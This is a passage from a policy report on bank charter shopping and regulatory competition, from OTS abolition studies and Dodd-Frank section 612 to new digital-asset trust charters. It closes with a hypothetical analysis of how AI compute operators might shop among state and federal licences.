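An earlier draft by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) listed industry capture as a partial cause. By 2013 they had concluded that nothing in the data supported corruption as an explanation. Because their conclusion changed between drafts, it is safer to say that their measures did not detect capture than that it was absent.

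### Thrifts after the OTS

On July 21, 2011, 649 federal thrifts moved from the OTS to the OCC, and 59 state-chartered thrifts moved to the FDIC. Together they were about a tenth of the country's depository institutions. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) compared these thrifts with commercial banks that kept the same supervisors. Because Congress moved all the thrifts, whether strong or weak, the comparison avoids the problem of banks choosing their own supervisor.

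They first checked that the new supervisors were stricter. Thrifts' ratio of nonperforming loans jumped by about 0.4 percentage points after the transfer, or roughly 30 percent of the average ratio, and their provisions for losses rose too. The quarterly chance of an enforcement action rose by 0.2 percentage points, from an average of 0.7 percent. The jump came right after the transfer, so a slow decline in the quality of the thrifts' loans is an unlikely cause. Accounting practice explains part of the jump, because the OTS had let thrifts wait until foreclosure to write off a bad loan, whereas the OCC required a write-off as soon as the loan looked uncollectible.

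Granja and Leuz then looked at small-business loans, using the county-level reports that larger banks and thrifts must file. They compared thrifts with commercial banks lending in the same county in the same year, so that a local boom would affect both. After the transfer, thrifts' small-business lending rose by about 9 percent relative to the banks'.

The increase in lending came from thrifts with plenty of capital. Thrifts with little capital cut their lending, and those whose capital was below 10 percent of risk-weighted assets cut it substantially. This helps reconcile the study with what Correia and colleagues found in the crisis. A strict supervisor makes a bank recognize losses, which forces a weakly capitalized bank to shrink. By 2011 most surviving thrifts could absorb the losses.

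Absorbing a loss does not by itself make a thrift lend more, so Granja and Leuz looked for changes in management. Among thrifts with publicly traded shares, executive directors became 4 percentage points more likely to leave, compared with an average of about 8 percent, and more thrifts adopted formal models of credit risk. Small-business lending rose most at thrifts that made such changes. Thrifts also made fewer mortgage loans. Part of the shift probably reflects the kinds of lending the new examiners were used to, because business lending grew more where the local OCC office mostly oversaw banks whose mix of loans was very different from the thrifts'.

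To measure the effect on local business, Granja and Leuz calculated the share of each county's bank deposits held at OTS thrifts in June 2010, excluding the many counties that had none. In counties with a larger share, more businesses opened after the transfer and more closed. Both effects were small: each rate rose by about 0.6 percent for a typical difference in share. Granja and Leuz interpret this as thrifts no longer renewing loans to failing firms and lending to new ones instead, although they could not see who the borrowers were.

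These results weaken the argument that a lenient supervisor mainly spares banks unnecessary requirements. If the OTS had been doing that, healthy thrifts should have lent less under the OCC. But the transfer changed more than strictness, because thrifts also lost a supervisor that specialized in home loans. The findings also cover only the first years of a recovery.

### Leniency on consumer protection

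Loan losses and capital affect soundness, meaning whether a bank can survive. Consumer protection concerns how a bank treats its customers, and a supervisor can be strict about one and permissive about the other. The clearest example is the OCC's preemption rules of January 2004, in which the OCC exempted national banks from many state lending laws and claimed that it alone could inspect and supervise them.

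The rules also covered national banks' operating subsidiaries, which are typically companies chartered under state law. Some state officials told GAO they feared that banks would create more of these subsidiaries to avoid state regulation. A count of charter conversions would miss this form of regulatory arbitrage because the bank's own charter would not change.

Most of the state officials GAO contacted thought the rules had limited what they could do for consumers, and some found national banks less willing to cooperate on complaints. Others had noticed little change. GAO had picked six states partly because they were interested in the issue, so these views may not be typical, and interviews cannot show whether borrowers got worse loans. The OCC still enforced federal consumer law, including the ban on unfair and deceptive practices and the limits on predatory mortgages. It said some state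 laws, such as those on fair lending, might still apply.

Even so, for a bank that disliked a state's predatory-lending law, the federal charter was more permissive on that subject, regardless of how the OCC viewed the bank's loan losses.

Calling a supervisor "lenient" is incomplete without saying what it is lenient about. The OTS was lenient about loan losses compared with the OCC, and the states were lenient on ratings compared with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Neither comparison covers consumer protection, because the CAMELS rating is about a bank's soundness, and neither ranks the OCC against the states on soundness. When Agarwal and colleagues compared all supervisors, the OCC at first looked tougher than the states, but the difference disappeared once they followed the same banks over time. National banks do not rotate between supervisors, so that estimate relies on the few banks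 that switched charters.

### What a rating measures

Both experiments, and Rezende's work on switching, treat a rating as a measure of how strict a supervisor is. But a rating also contains facts about the bank, some of which only examiners know. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Federal Reserve economists Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much of this information ratings contain. They studied 25,245 ratings that the Federal Reserve gave to 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. These ratings also run from 1 to 5, but the Federal Reserve assigns all of them, so differences between agencies don't affect the results.

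A model that predicted each rating from the company's accounts, its share price if it had one, and its previous rating explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. Investors could not necessarily predict ratings this well, because the previous rating is confidential and already includes what examiners learned last time.

Beyhaghi and colleagues then studied the difference between the actual rating and the prediction. The difference was larger when examiners had visited in person, when their office was within 50 miles, and when the company had no publicly traded shares. In those situations, examiners should have the most information that outsiders lack. But the test uses only the size of the difference, not its direction. An examiner who works near a bank might know it better, or might have stronger feelings about it.

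They also found that strictness varied among examiners. If an examiner's ratings of other companies averaged one grade harsher than predicted, their rating of the next company tended to be a quarter of a grade harsher. A bank that switches and gets a better rating may therefore have been assigned a more lenient examiner rather than moved to a more lenient agency. These differences should average out over hundreds of switches, but they might explain a single case like Colonial's.

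A company rated one grade worse than predicted had more capital and about 6 percent fewer assets the following year. A company rated one grade too generously later had more bad loans. Beyhaghi and colleagues see these responses as evidence that examiners had found something real. The rise in bad loans fits that reading, but the drop in assets is weaker evidence, because a bank has to respond to a harsh rating even if the rating is wrong.

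Correia and colleagues provide a stronger reason to think examiners learn things outsiders do not. Banks often corrected their published accounts right after an examination, especially when they were in trouble. These corrections could account for up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. CAMELS ratings also strongly predicted failure within a year, though partly because supervisors who give a bad rating often go on to close the bank.

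Compared with the model's predictions, Federal Reserve ratings were most lenient during the 2007–2009 crisis, strictest in 2014, and lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. The crisis figure may partly reflect examiners who were slow to catch up with rapidly worsening accounts. These supervisors charged no examination fees, and the companies they rated could not escape them by switching a bank from a state to a national charter. Countrywide escaped only by turning its bank into a thrift. Leniency can evidently rise and fall with the economy even when supervisors compete little for banks.

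### Whether supervisors relaxed to win banks

The natural experiments measure how much supervisors differ, but they do not test whether any supervisor relaxed its standards to attract or keep banks, as Burns alleged. In the rotation, both examiners take turns at each state bank, and the schedule does not change how much a state fears losing the bank. The abolition of the OTS shows that its standards were looser but not why. Granja and Leuz mention a lack of resources, capture by special interests and a wish to hide past failures as possible reasons. The OCC demanded more corrections from thrifts in the OTS's former western region, whose director had approved IndyMac's backdated capital. Fees funded the OTS in every region, so this regional difference suggests that local relationships also mattered.

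Two findings by Agarwal and colleagues are consistent with competition. State examiners were about 30 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, toward banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay more in fees and can more easily afford to leave. But they also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the pattern fits the other explanations equally well. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees. They also found that states with more lenient examiners gained more new state banks. Leniency might have attracted those banks, or something else about the states might have caused both.

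Within about five years, 88 of the 649 thrifts that moved to the OCC had left for another federal supervisor. Granja and Leuz consider this flow too small to distort their results. But it is 14 percent of those thrifts, while Rosen found that only a little over 10 percent of all banks had switched at all in 27 years. Some of the thrifts were probably avoiding the OCC's strictness, although others may have wanted lower fees or a charter better suited to their business.

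A direct test would need an event that made a supervisor more anxious to keep its banks without changing the banks. New York's loss of fees from JPMorgan Chase and HSBC in 2004 might qualify. If losing fees makes supervisors lenient, New York's examiners should have become more lenient with their remaining banks, compared with the federal examiners who alternated with them. The effect might be small, since New York found other firms to charge.

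## The rules on switching since 2009 and the new demand for federal charters

Between 2009 and 2011, Congress and the federal agencies made it harder for troubled banks to switch charters, closed the OTS and limited the OCC's power to override state law. They did this without waiting for proof that supervisors had relaxed their standards to win banks. Two developments have tested those reforms since 2025. A Texas bank converted to a national charter while still under a formal order, and dozens of companies, many of them in digital assets, applied for new federal charters.

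### Restrictions on troubled banks

The agencies moved first. In July 2009 the FFIEC (2009) issued its Statement on Regulatory Conversions, at a time when downgrades and enforcement actions were becoming more frequent. Banks were to switch only for "legitimate business and strategic reasons", and the agencies agreed on several expectations:

- A supervisor should not entertain an application from a bank with a serious enforcement action pending.
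- The new supervisor should consult the old one, which should hand over its examination plans, including any downgrade or order it is preparing.
- If the bank has a rating of 3 or worse, or is about to get one, the new chartering agency also consults the FDIC as insurer and the Federal Reserve as supervisor of the parent company.
- The bank keeps its rating, and the new supervisor reconsiders it only after a proper on-site examination. Any corrective program continues.

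These rules closely match the problems in the case records. Colonial left the OCC with an order in draft, the FDIC had no say, and Vineyard's new supervisor did not know what its old ones had done. Carrying ratings over addresses Rezende's finding that banks that switched got better ratings, but his data end in 2012, too early to judge whether the rule worked. The statement is only guidance, and almost any bank can supply a legitimate business reason for switching.

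Congress put part of this into law in 2010. Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act bars a bank from converting between state and national charters while it is under a cease-and-desist order, another formal enforcement order, or a memorandum of understanding on a significant supervisory matter. A state bank also cannot become national while under a final enforcement action by a state attorney general.

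In their *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012), the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors noted that the 2009 guidance covers more situations than the statute does. An order still in draft does not trigger the statute's bar on switching. The old supervisor only has to warn the new one that an order is likely and share its files. Section 612 alone would therefore probably not have stopped Colonial, although the 2009 guidance should have. The bar does not apply when a state bank joins or leaves the Federal Reserve System, even though that changes its federal examiner.

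Section 612 has an exception, which works as follows:

1. The bank's prospective federal supervisor sends written notice to the agencies that issued the order, with a plan for fixing the problem.
2. Those agencies have 30 days to object to the conversion or to the plan. An objection from either stops the conversion.
3. If neither objects, the new supervisor must carry out the plan.

The agencies expected such exceptions to be rare. They had in mind banks that had already dealt with most of the problem, or whose circumstances had changed substantially, for instance through new owners or managers.

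The current supervisor's veto is the strongest part of the rules, because that agency knows the bank best and would lose the bank's fees if it let the bank switch. The FDIC has no veto unless it issued the enforcement order, although its insurance fund pays if the bank fails.

### The end of the OTS and narrower preemption

Abolishing the OTS removed an agency that depended heavily on a few large fee payers. It also closed the route Countrywide had used to put its bank and its parent company under one lighter supervisor, because the Federal Reserve took over supervising thrifts' parent companies. But Congress did not change how the OCC and the states fund themselves.

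Congress also made the national charter less useful for avoiding state consumer law. Mullin explains that under Dodd-Frank, the OCC can override a state consumer protection law only if the law discriminates against national banks or significantly interferes with their powers. The OCC must justify its decision for each law with substantial evidence, and courts no longer defer to its view. National banks' operating subsidiaries completely lost their exemption from state law, which ended the form of arbitrage that state officials had described to GAO. The new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set a national minimum for consumer protection.

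| Weakness | Reform | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A bank leaves while its supervisor is drafting an order | 2009 statement; duty to share information under section 612 | The statutory bar does not apply until an order is in force |
| A bank leaves an order behind | Section 612 | The agency that issued the order can let the bank go |
| A new supervisor gives a generous rating | Ratings carry over | The new supervisor can change the rating after its own examination |
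| An agency depends on a few large firms | Abolition of the OTS | The OCC and the states still rely on fees |
| A national charter avoids state consumer law | Narrower preemption | The OCC decides first whether a state law interferes too much |

### Banks move to the states

Banks kept switching charters after the reforms. Over the following decade, moves to state charters outnumbered moves to national charters by about 25 to 2, a much wider gap than from 1990 to 2004.

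Most banks that left the national system were small community banks. Arthur Wilmarth told Mullin that a state regulator was more likely than the OCC to answer a small bank's phone call. A bank lost little by leaving because of the states' wild-card statutes, also called parity laws. Narrower preemption also made the national charter less valuable.

States advertised these advantages. Tennessee promoted its accessibility and lower fees, and Texas promoted "lower costs" and "super parity". The OCC responded with an outreach campaign and two rounds of fee cuts.

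Almost all the banks that took state charters also joined the Federal Reserve System, which suggests that most were not looking for a lenient examiner, though the switching resembles the competition Burns complained about. Agarwal and colleagues had found that the Federal Reserve was tougher than the FDIC when each was compared with state examiners, so a bank that mainly wanted leniency would have had more reason to stay out of the System and be examined by the FDIC. Lower fees and easier access to officials explain the pattern better, though milder ratings from state examiners may also have appealed to the banks.

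### United Texas Bank

Some recent switches from state to national charters look routine. UBS Bank USA, the Utah-chartered bank of the Swiss group UBS, applied for a national charter in October 2025, after Fifth Third had done the same. United Texas Bank of Dallas was a harder case because it was under a formal order when it applied in November.

In May 2023 examiners found significant deficiencies in how the bank's directors and senior managers ran it, and in its controls against money laundering by foreign banks and virtual-currency customers. The bank agreed to the Federal Reserve and Texas Department of Banking's *Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* (2024), which took effect in August 2024. The section 612 bar then applied to it.

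On May 15, 2026, the OCC approved United Texas Bank's conversion under the section 612 exception. According to the OCC's *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026), both the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking had notified it that they did not object. The Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed the same day that it accepted both the conversion and the OCC's plan. Governor Michael Barr disagreed in his *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank* (2026). He described section 612 as a limit on "charter shopping" and said exceptions needed compelling reasons, and he found none in this case.

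The OCC required the bank to accept a new order with "substantively similar" remedies within three business days of converting. The conversion took effect on June 12, and the OCC signed its *Consent Order* (2026) on June 16. Comparing the two orders gives a mixed result:

- The new order continues the plans that the earlier supervisors had approved on board oversight, money laundering, customer checks, suspicious transactions and sanctions.
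- It adds a duty to fix the findings of an examination that began in September 2025, and to look for foreign shell banks hidden behind customers.
- It drops the section on corporate governance, which had required a plan for the qualifications and composition of the board and for management succession.
- It also drops a requirement to improve the information that reaches the board about compliance.

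Under the 2012 interagency statement, the new supervisor's plan was expected to explain any requirement it left out. Neither the OCC's published approval nor its order gives such an explanation. The bank may have already completed the governance work, or the OCC may have thought it unnecessary.

In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the OCC for its reasons and urged it to revoke the charter, arguing that the bank did not meet the agencies' criteria for an exception. The bank may have had a better case than she allowed, because the agencies had named new management as a possible ground for an exception, and the chief executive who signed the 2024 order no longer held the post. But the OCC did not publicly rely on the change of management, and the need for a new order indicates that the bank had not yet solved its money-laundering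 problems.

Citing the bank's own press release, Warren also wrote that regulators had approved only a few exceptions since 2010. But according to Bankers Digest's *United Texas Bank Nurtures a Digital Future with Conversion to National Charter*, the bank called itself one of the few institutions to convert at all in that announcement, which is a claim about all conversions rather than exceptions.

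Unlike Colonial, United Texas did not escape supervision for its known problems, and it left with the consent of the agencies that had found them. The Federal Reserve ended its order on September 2, almost three months after the OCC's order replaced it (Federal Reserve, 2026). But the case shows that the veto in section 612 protects against a lenient new supervisor only if the old one is willing to use it, and it does little when the leaders of both agencies favor lighter rules.

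### New charters for digital-asset firms

Section 612 restricts existing banks. A company starting a new bank can choose its supervisor, and since 2025 many more companies have chosen the OCC.

| Period | New-charter applications to the OCC |
|---|---|
| 1990–2008 | More than 1,000, or over 50 a year |
| 2011–2014 | Fewer than four a year |
| 2025 | 18 |
| 18 months to August 2026 | 40, or about 27 a year |

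The OCC (2026) gave the figure for 1990–2008 and said applications then fell by 90 percent. The 2025 count is from Banking Dive, and the other two figures come from an August news release by the OCC (2026). Demand has therefore recovered to about half its level before the crisis. The mix of applicants has also changed. Comptroller Jonathan Gould told an industry audience in Wyoming that 23 of the latest 40 applications involved digital assets, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

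Many of these companies want a national trust charter. A trust bank looks after assets for customers and acts on their behalf, but does not ordinarily take deposits or make loans. Brandon Milhorn, president of CSBS, said in a speech that by early March 2026 the OCC had received 18 applications for these charters from digital-asset firms and had conditionally approved eight (*Building a Durable Bank Supervisory Framework*, 2026). Coinbase, the largest American digital-currency exchange, got conditional approval in April (American Banker, *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026*, 2026). Circle, which issues a stablecoin, got final approval in July (Lucy, *Circle is granted a trust bank charter from the OCC*, 2026). Three more firms won conditional approval on one day in September (Lucy, *OCC OKs three digital asset firms for trust bank charters*, 2026).

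In July the OCC returned a charter application from the digital-asset firm Zerohash without a decision, a first for the agency according to *Zerohash charter application returned in first for OCC* (Lucy, 2026). The company planned to apply again.

#### The February 2026 rule

In February 2026 the OCC changed its chartering regulation to settle what a trust bank may do. It replaced "fiduciary activities", meaning the management of assets on behalf of others, with the statute's wording, "operations of a trust company and activities related thereto". The OCC's *National Bank Chartering* (2026) bulletin said the rule, effective April 1, neither expanded nor contracted the agency's authority.

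State supervisors disagreed. In *OCC Charters Must Adhere to National Bank Act* (2026), CSBS argued that a trust bank must do mainly fiduciary work, and that any other limited-purpose bank must take insured deposits. Milhorn said the OCC was combining parts of separate legal powers into "Franken-charters". He said courts had once stopped the OCC from creating a trust company under its general banking powers, and Congress had then given it a specific power to do so in 1978. He objected most to the OCC's plan to decide the limits charter by charter, because outsiders would learn what a new bank may do only after the OCC approved it, if at all.

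The states compete with the OCC for these firms, so their objection is partly self-interested. The Independent Community Bankers of America also has a stake, because its members could lose business to the newcomers. It sued the OCC on October 2, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority (Williams, 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). The suit threatens 21 trust charters, according to *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge* (Sanneh, 2026). The plaintiffs' task is easier because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

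Gould says he wants to reverse a long decline in new banks, and he announced that "America and the OCC are once again open for business." Fees are an unlikely motive, since the OCC has a surplus and has just cut its rates. The closest precedent is James Saxon in the 1960s. Scott treated him as unusual, but a Comptroller with strong views can evidently set off this kind of competition without budget pressure.

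### Preemption returns

The OCC is also testing the limits that Congress placed on preemption. On the day it approved United Texas Bank, it finalized two rules on mortgage escrow accounts, in which a lender holds a borrower's money for property taxes and insurance. Some states make lenders pay interest on that money. One rule lets each bank decide whether to pay interest, and the other declares that federal law preempts the state laws, according to *Ten State Attorneys General Seek to Invalidate OCC Mortgage Escrow Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Hinshaw.

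Milhorn had attacked the proposals in March. Twelve states had such laws, and he said the OCC had examined only New York's, and only briefly, before proposing to override all twelve and any similar future law. In 2024 the Supreme Court had called for a careful comparison with earlier cases, and two federal appeals courts had since held that such laws were not preempted.

Ten state attorneys general sued in August, arguing that Congress had already made clear that national banks must pay interest on certain escrow accounts where state law requires it (Oregon Department of Justice, *Complaint*, 2026). If the OCC wins, a national charter will again free a bank from state laws it dislikes, without changing how strictly examiners judge its loans. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* that critics say the agency is reviving the approach Congress curtailed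 after the crisis.

### Two tracks for stablecoin issuers

The GENIUS Act of 2025 created a new kind of licence for issuing payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers promise a fixed value, usually one dollar. Congress kept the choice between state and federal supervisors but limited it. A bank can issue stablecoins through a subsidiary under its usual federal supervisor. A company that is not a bank can seek approval from the OCC or from a state.

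Two provisions limit competition between the tracks. The state track is open only to issuers with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding. An issuer that grows past that size must either move to joint federal and state oversight within 360 days or stop issuing new coins until it is back under the limit. Federal regulators can waive this requirement. The state's rules must also be "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The Treasury sets the principles for that test, and a committee of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC reviews each state's rules.

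This design addresses two weaknesses of the dual banking system. The size limit puts the largest issuers, which a state would most want to keep, under federal oversight. The threshold is only about 3 percent of the whole stablecoin market, which Milhorn put at about $300 billion. The similarity test sets a minimum standard that no state can undercut, and the OCC, which competes with the states for issuers, has no seat on the committee that applies the test.

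But the test compares written rules, while Rosen's work on bank supervision suggests that much depends on how examiners use their judgment. A state could adopt every federal requirement and still examine its issuers leniently. Federal regulators could be lenient too. Milhorn complained that the OCC's draft rule gave the agency wide discretion to let trust banks that issue stablecoins go beyond the activities the act lists. Gould said in August that the OCC planned to finish the rule by November.

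### Whether the reforms stopped charter shopping

The agencies and Congress let banks keep choosing their supervisors but tried to stop them from switching to escape correction. They largely succeeded for banks under a formal order. The Washington Post found about 30 banks that had escaped federal action by switching supervisors. Today those banks would need the consent of the agency that acted against them. United Texas obtained that consent, but it is a single case and most of the old requirements survived, so it doesn't show that the bar is a formality.

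It is much harder to tell how well the rules work on banks that see trouble coming. A bank that switches charters after a poor examination, but before anyone drafts an order, faces only the 2009 guidance and the sharing of files. Outsiders cannot check how well these work, because ratings and draft orders are confidential. Agencies could show this by publishing, without names, banks' ratings before and after they switched.

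The contest over new charters is far more visible, but it fits the definition of charter shopping less well. Trust charters and preemption offer companies wider powers and one set of rules instead of many, which can attract a well-run firm as much as a reckless one. The deposit insurance fund does not cover a trust bank's custody business or a stablecoin, so losses could fall on customers, who have more reason than insured depositors to ask who supervises the company. Customers might still all try to withdraw at once if they lost confidence, and Milhorn has questioned whether the OCC could wind down a failing issuer quickly enough to avoid a government bailout.

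## State and federal licensing choices for compute operators

Compute operators are firms that run data centers with enough AI chips to train or serve the most capable models. They have no equivalent of a bank charter. As of December 2026, no federal or state law appears to require a licence to run such a facility because of its AI work, and no agency decides whether an operator is fit to run AI chips. Like owners of other large industrial sites, operators need building permits, a power connection and environmental approvals.

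An operator licence, meaning government permission to run a compute facility, is hypothetical, and there is no record of operators shopping for one. Any account of how they might do so is inferred from banking and from the rules that governments have adopted or proposed for AI models.

### Current American rules

The federal government tests advanced models before release only if their developers agree. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, lets federal agencies vet a model's national security risks for up to a month before its public release (Newsday, 2026). The order disclaims any intention to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration reportedly finished the testing framework in August but kept it confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged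 the President in September to publish it.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and have minimum standards for technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the largest fleets of data centers, are not among the six.

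State laws also apply to developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to disclose how they manage severe risks. SB 53 is already in force, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law. Illinois's legislature has passed a similar bill that adds independent audits, which IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, considers its main distinguishing feature. None of the three covers a company that only rents out chips.

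Two bills in Congress come a little closer to an operator licence. One is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill that went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate such a model without filing a yearly statement with the Commerce Department and paying a fee. But the statement mainly identifies the company and its owners, and the bill gives Commerce no grounds for rejecting a developer it considers unsafe.

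The other is Senator Mark Warner's data-center bill, which the law firm King & Spalding analyzed in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it does AI work, would have to disclose its electricity use, water use and backup power. States could choose to collect the disclosures and impose the bill's fines themselves, and King & Spalding expects some state attorneys general to be stricter than others. The firm does not expect the bill to pass in its current form this session.

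### Whether export controls already work as a licence

Some critics think the government already licenses the most capable models in effect. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) bases this argument on events in the weeks after the June order. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. In July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. On this view, OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

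The episode shows that Commerce can pull a model from the market and that at least one competitor held back when the government asked. It is weaker evidence of a licensing system, because companies had no published criteria to meet and the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

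These controls leave little room for charter shopping, because no state can waive a federal export control. The risk is closer to that of having a single supervisor, and secrecy makes it worse. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Courts could review the final orders. The bill would make these emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

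Commerce also restricted models rather than the data centers that ran them. Unlike the export controls, an operator licence would raise the question of what exactly the government would be licensing.

### What a licence could attach to

Nearly every bank wants deposit insurance, which comes with federal oversight, so banks have a strong reason to stay inside the system. Compute operators would need a comparable reason to get a licence, such as access to chips, government contracts or legal protection, unless the law required one to run a large facility.

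A government could attach license conditions to a company, a building, a stock of chips, a customer or a training run. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed rules based on the customer. Cloud companies would verify who was renting very large amounts of computing power and report high-risk customers to the government. These companies already track the hours each customer uses on their chips for billing, and they can cut off access at any time, whereas a government can't take back a chip once it has let it leave the country.

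Nobody has measured how fast an operator could move each of these things, so the times below are rough estimates.

| What the licence attaches to | Existing or proposed example | How an operator could move it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Bank charter | Form a new company and transfer the business | Days to form it; months if lenders and customers must agree |
| Building | Disclosure rules for sites of 25 megawatts or more | Build elsewhere, or sell or lease the site | Years to build; months to sell |
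| Chips | Export controls on advanced chips | Ship servers to another site that has power and cooling | Weeks to months |
| Customer | Identity checks that Egan and Heim propose | Serve the customer through another provider or affiliate | Days, if there is spare capacity |
| Training run | Rules that apply above 10^26 operations | Start it elsewhere, or copy its saved progress to another cluster | Days, if a suitable cluster is free |

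Of the things a regulator could license, a building is the hardest to move. But if two authorities can license the same site, an operator can switch between them on paper and leave the servers where they are. Fifth Third changed supervisors this way in about three and a half months without closing a branch. If only one authority can license the site, the operator has a choice only when it decides where to build.

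Customers and training runs are the easiest to move and the closest to the danger, since a model's capabilities come from training and the harm comes from its use. A licence that covered only buildings would give a regulator a stable list of sites but no direct control over what tenants did there. Egan and Heim saw that a customer could stay under the threshold in their own scheme by dividing its work among several providers, so they wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They also suggested covering technology companies that train models on their own chips, which have no outside provider to check them.

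### An operator with sites in two states

Suppose Congress copied the dual banking system and let every operator choose between a federal license and a state one. Halden Compute, an invented company, has a 300-megawatt site in State A and a 200-megawatt site in State B, and rents most of its chips to AI developers. The sites and chips cost $20 billion. A federal license costs $10 million a year and requires a security inspection before a new facility opens. State A has similar rules. State B wants more data centers, so it charges $2 million and accepts the operator's own report in place of an inspection.

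Halden would first consider where to incorporate. If a company's state of incorporation could license all its sites, Halden could form a subsidiary in State B and run both sites under State B's licence without moving any servers. State A would then have no power to inspect the 300 megawatts within its borders. Delaware's position in corporate law rests on a similar rule. If each site's location determined which state could license it, State B could license only its own 200 megawatts, and Halden would choose between State A and the federal government for the other 300. Butler and Macey described this narrower choice for banks.

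Halden would probably put the licence in a subsidiary with few other assets, as is common for large construction projects. If a regulator revoked the licence, the parent company could form another subsidiary and apply to a different authority. In banking, the Federal Reserve reduces this problem by supervising parent companies. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would similarly bind a developer's affiliates and successors and anyone who knowingly acted together with them.

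#### Owner, operator and tenant

Halden might not need to change its licence if it could avoid being the operator. One company could own the land and building, another could own the chips, a contractor could staff the site, and an AI developer could rent the whole cluster and direct the training. The landlord could truthfully say that it only collects rent, the contractor that it only maintains machines, and the developer that it runs no data center.

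Companies already divide data centers in these ways for ordinary reasons, such as raising money from property investors, so a regulator would have as much trouble determining their motives as outsiders had with JPMorgan's and Fifth Third's conversions. Divided control would complicate compliance even with Warner's disclosure bill. King & Spalding advise the parties to a project to work out who controls the data on power, water and land, and to allocate the reporting duties in their contracts. The bill would cancel confidentiality clauses that prevented this reporting, including those that bind landlords and utilities. A licence that covered the security of AI models would need to apply to at least as many companies, some of which would know nothing about the models.

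#### Size thresholds

A threshold spares small firms from rules meant for large ones, but it also gives large firms a reason to split up. If the licence applied to facilities of 100 megawatts or more, Halden could split its 300-megawatt site into four 75-megawatt buildings, each owned by a separate company. With fast enough connections between the buildings, a tenant could still train one model across all four.

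Warner's bill shows how drafting affects this. It would deny a valuable tax write-off to AI data centers without a green-building certificate, and its definition covers a "group of structures" as well as a single one, which would make Halden's division harder. But a site would count only if at least 20 percent of it were used for AI, and King & Spalding point out that the bill has no method for calculating the percentage. An operator might measure floor space, electricity or the number of machines, whichever gave the lowest figure.

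Thresholds for companies also have gaps. The FRONTIER Act would add up the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over three years, so a company could not avoid the thresholds by splitting into subsidiaries. But the Act's strictest duties would apply only to developers with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A company that had spent $30 billion on AI but had very little revenue would avoid those duties without restructuring.

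#### How the states would respond

The fees would hardly influence Halden's choice. State B's licence costs $8 million a year less than the federal one, a saving equal to 0.04 percent of what the sites and chips cost. Delay costs far more. If $20 billion of buildings and chips lost their value evenly over five years, each idle day would cost about $11 million, so a licence that let Halden open a facility of that size 30 days sooner would be worth about $330 million.

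States that wanted Halden's next site would therefore compete mainly on speed, and the quickest way to speed up a licence is to inspect less before the facility opens. A state that did this would gain construction work and tax revenue but bear little of the risk, because the victims of a stolen or misused model could be anywhere, just as the national insurance fund paid when a state's lenient banks failed. State A would then have to relax its own inspections or lose the expansion to State B, which is the competition in laxity that Burns described. As with banks, though, the same switching would happen if the federal inspection were mostly a formality that wasted a month.

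States compete for data centers, and many of them, Virginia most prominently, exempt servers and other data-center equipment from sales tax to attract projects. These exemptions show that states will give up revenue to attract projects, but not whether they would relax safety rules. A tax exemption costs the state money, so the state has some reason to stop. Most of the harm from lax inspection falls on other people, which suggests that states might offer it more readily than tax breaks. On the other hand, officials who are willing to give up revenue might not want to be blamed for a disaster, as Scott thought of bank supervisors.

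Local opposition has the opposite effect. The Center for American Progress observes that public distrust of AI increasingly takes the form of anger at data centers. Opponents commonly complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

Such anger can limit competition for investment when projects burden residents, but it is less likely to stop a state from being lenient about AI. A state could answer all those complaints with rules on water, noise and electricity prices without ever checking whether an operator could protect a model from theft. If some towns refuse projects, places that still welcome data centers also gain bargaining power because the remaining sites become more valuable.

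### Federal limits on state rules

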